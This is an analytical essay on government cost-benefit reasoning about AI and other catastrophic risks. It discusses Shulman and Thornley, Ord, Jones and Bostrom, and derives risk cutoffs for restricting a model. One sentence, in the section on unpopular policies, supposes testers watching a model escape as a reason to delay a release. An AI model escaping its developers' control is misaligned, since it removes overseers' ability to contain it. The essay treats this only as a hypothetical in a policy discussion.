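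Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

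They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The listed costs add up to $319.6 billion over ten years, of which AI accounts for at most $10 billion, and they round the total up to $400 billion. They assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. At least five of at most nine billion people would die in a catastrophe, so the benefit to Americans works out as follows:

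| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 | $646 billion |
| Share going to Americans already alive | 80% of $646 billion | About $517 billion |

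The benefits exceed the $400 billion cost even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. They used the lowest official value of a life and the highest official discount rate, and they assumed that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, and with that figure the benefits are over five times the cost. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

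### Why should a longtermist stop there?

Shulman and Thornley call a strong longtermist policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place, because most voters would soon withdraw their support. Under such a policy, a government might pay scientists large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation would also deprive people of new cures, as it did the 1,000 patients in the earlier examples.

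They also think that longtermists would lose little by accepting cost-benefit analysis, because many of the best ways to prevent extinction are also cheap ways to save people now alive. Once a government has paid for those, further spending achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

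This is a good argument about probabilities, but it won't satisfy a longtermist who maximises expected value. If stopping at cost-benefit analysis left an extra risk of only one in 100,000, the expected loss would still be 10^11 lives out of 10^16. Shulman and Thornley therefore also need their political argument. Longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and people who fear that longtermists would go too far may shut them out of politics altogether. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to staying within the limits of cost-benefit analysis, in private lobbying as well as in public.

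### Five dollars a head for the future

Future people can still count to the extent that present people care about them. That concern can be measured by altruistic willingness to pay, which is what citizens would pay to uphold moral commitments such as protecting wilderness or helping strangers. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley suggest refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they would fail an analysis that counted only those people's safety.

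Counting moral commitments has precedents. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies each to help those who do.

Longtermists can raise the amount by persuading people. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when respondents also supposed that future life would be much better than life today.

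A few dollars per person would pay for refuges but would hardly change a capability threshold. Suppose each American would pay $5 purely for the sake of future people to lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At $11.8 million per life, the same reduction is worth $11,800 to each American for their own safety. Concern for future people would therefore raise the value of preventing extinction by only 0.04%. To halve the cutoff, each person would have to pay as much for future people as for themselves.

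### Are unpopular policies wrong, or only infeasible?

In the comments on the 2023 forum version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Ord objected to the phrase "democratically unacceptable", which could mean either that voters would never let a policy last or that a government would do wrong by adopting it. Ord thought only the first claim was well supported and suggested "democratically infeasible" instead. He argued that we elect representatives to act on our ideals as well as our interests, and that we admire leaders who saw what was right before the public did, as some did about slavery. Another commenter pointed out that today's voters would reject a ban on factory farms, but that it isn't wrong to campaign for one.

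Thornley replied that he had no objection to campaigning, including on behalf of future generations, but that he considered it both wrong and infeasible for governments to go far beyond what present people are willing to pay.

Ord agreed that it is undemocratic to spend more than citizens would pay in extreme cases, such as halving everyone's income to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. But he pointed out that governments often adopt inefficient safety rules, and that a rule that costs $10 million to save a tenth of a life doesn't seem undemocratic. Thornley accepted this and proposed that a policy is unacceptable when its cost exceeds what citizens would pay both by a large factor and by a large amount of money.

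A cutoff of 10^-13 fails on both counts. It would restrict a model that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity. That restriction saves about 0.0003 American lives in expectation, worth roughly $3,900. If the 1,000 patients are Americans, it costs $11.8 billion.

Ord is right that unpopularity alone doesn't make a policy wrong. On the public reason view, the government might be unable to justify a very strict cutoff to the patients even if a majority voted for it, but it might easily justify an unpopular delay if testers had just watched the model escape.

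### A cutoff for the people of one country

Shulman and Thornley write about spending, not capability thresholds. The cutoffs below are an original extension of their method.

Suppose again that all 1,000 patients are Americans. If each life is worth $11.8 million, a false positive costs $11.8 billion, and a false negative, which kills 330 million Americans, costs about $3.9 quadrillion. If restriction removes the whole risk, the earlier formula, C / (C + rL), gives a cutoff of about 3 × 10^-6, or one in 330,000. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the cutoff is about 3 × 10^-5.

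The dollar value of a life cancels out when there are lives on both sides of the comparison, but it matters when a false positive causes losses other than deaths. If restricting a safe model deprived Americans of $11.8 billion in goods and services but killed nobody, the cutoff would be about 5 × 10^-6 at $7 million per life and 2 × 10^-6 at $16.5 million.

Other changes to the example matter more:

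| Change | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 × 10^-6 |
| Extinction would come in ten years, and we discount it at 7% a year | 6.0 × 10^-6 |
| Restriction removes a tenth of the risk | 3.0 × 10^-5 |
| Restriction removes a tenth of the risk and has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity itself | 4.0 × 10^-5 |
| The patients live all over the world, and we count only the Americans among them | 1.25 × 10^-7 |

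In the last row, about 41 of the 1,000 patients are Americans, and the cutoff is the same as for the whole present population. So counting only Americans doesn't make the cutoff less strict unless they also bear more than their share of the loss from a false positive.

For the case in the fourth row, a longtermist who counted 10^16 future lives would use the earlier cutoff of about 10^-5, which is only four times stricter.

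Every cutoff in the table is far below 5%, the cutoff used by the more cautious of OpenAI's imagined reviewers. A government that cared only about its living citizens would restrict a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, even if 1,000 of those citizens died waiting for it.

### How reliable are the inputs?

The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment explains what the estimate means but gives little reason to believe it. On their cautious assumptions, the package would fail a cost-benefit test if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

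Ord also argued that if the package as a whole only just passes, its less effective parts probably fail, so a government should buy a smaller one. The case is also much weaker in smaller and poorer countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and Ord estimated that its government values a statistical life at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the American figure. The whole package would therefore bring Britain about 25 times less benefit, so even a benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8.

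Thornley added the less cautious calculation to the paper in response to Ord. He also answered that countries could share the cost, and that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But nobody has shown that these estimates are unbiased, and Russell's advice to Pascal suggests that speculative figures often need lowering.

The case for preventing pandemics has better evidence behind it. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. AI has no comparable record, and a regulator couldn't use any available forecast to determine whether a particular model's chance of ending humanity is above or below one in 330,000.

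The value of a statistical life also may not apply to much larger risks, because economists estimate it from risks of around one in 10,000. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual GDP per head. By the same arithmetic, a person would pay $10 million to avoid certain death, which few people could afford.

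This worry is weaker near the cutoff. If a model has a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each American faces a three-in-a-million risk, and avoiding that risk is worth about $36 per person. People make similar choices when they buy smoke alarms.

Allowing for everyone dying at once is harder. Someone who buys a bike helmet expects their children and friends to live on even if they die themselves. They might pay much more to avoid a risk that also threatened their children and friends, which would justify a stricter cutoff. But a figure based on slight risks to anonymous people may also understate what a government owes to patients whom doctors can already name, which would justify a looser one.

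Cost-benefit analysis also involves contested values. Someone has to choose the discount rate and decide whether foreigners count. The value of a statistical life rises with income, so the same death counts for less in a poorer country. Analysts add up small benefits across people, which Scanlon's view forbids in some cases. They also weight each loss by its probability.

A government can still defend this method more easily than a method that counts 10^16 future lives. It already uses cost-benefit analysis for cars and power stations, and citizens can see that their own safety is counted. The assumptions are also easy to change. For example, a regulator could include harm to foreigners, as Shulman and Thornley note the Biden administration did when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions.

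### How much would self-interested people spend?

Jones asked how much of its income a country should spend to lower a one-off risk of extinction from AI if people care only about their own lives. He started from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

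If s is the share of GDP spent on safety, the best choice in Jones's model satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, multiplying the three values gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its GDP.

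That is a rough lower estimate. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, the best annual spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

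Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, still giving future generations no weight. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. For comparison, Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.14% of American GDP.

The runs with no spending combine a low risk with measures that do little to reduce it. If the money is five times less effective than in the main case, a government should spend nothing, even though the risk of extinction is still 1%. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model has the same problem when restriction removes only a small share of the risk.

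Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway, so safety spending costs people money but, unlike restriction, doesn't make them wait for AI's benefits. In an earlier paper (2024), Jones asked how much extinction risk we should accept for faster economic growth, and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended that model to allow for growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

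### What if faster AI would give people centuries of life?

Delay hardly matters if we count the whole future, as Bostrom argued in 2003, but it can matter a great deal to people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because these people will all eventually die if nobody builds it.

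He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%. Life expectancy stops rising at these limits, which are not risks that Bostrom recommends taking.

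The 97% figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the limit to about 44% by Bostrom's method, and the 7% rate that Shulman and Thornley used lowers it to about 26%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, since waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for people now alive under many assumptions, including these:

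| Risk of extinction if launched now | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year, with 3% discounting | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 6.8 months |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |

Bostrom thinks safety research will probably advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then study the actual system. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years.

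Bostrom's model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes everyone has a one in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. Most people who can expect to live another 40 years are unlikely to die in the next one.

People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not survive a long wait, so they have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the best delay. But if a treatment for ageing were likely to arrive without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer.

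Bostrom concludes that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't support any particular policy by itself. A badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or less careful countries, and a temporary ban could become permanent. A commenter on the paper worried that people would still quote it to argue for speed, although it leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse its narrow perspective as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a better view.

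In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, writes that the race affects his own chances of living to 65. Someone who shares that fear can still accept Bostrom's model, because at a risk of 20% or 50%, waiting is the better choice in the model if safety research is making reasonable progress.

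### From the surgery to a single model

We can use Bostrom's assumptions to calculate another set of cutoffs, which are again an original illustration. Suppose restricting a safe model postpones the 1,400-year lifespan for everyone. People who die in the meantime lose about as much as they would in an extinction, so we can compare the numbers directly. At 170,000 deaths a day, the 1,000 patients in the earlier examples represent less than nine minutes of delay. If restriction removes the whole risk, and we count all eight billion people now alive, the cutoffs are roughly:

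| Delay to life extension | People who die waiting | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 170,000 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| One month | 5.1 million | 6 × 10^-4 |
| One year | 62 million | 0.8% |

A cutoff of 0.8% is more than 60,000 times less strict than one in eight million. Both count the same eight billion people and differ only in how much we think a safe model would benefit them.

Few models could plausibly bring such medicine a whole year closer. If restricting a particular model has a 1% chance of delaying the medicine by a year, the expected number of people who die waiting is 620,000, and the cutoff is about 8 × 10^-5. A developer who wanted a more lenient cutoff would need evidence that this model, not just AI in general, would make the medicine available sooner.
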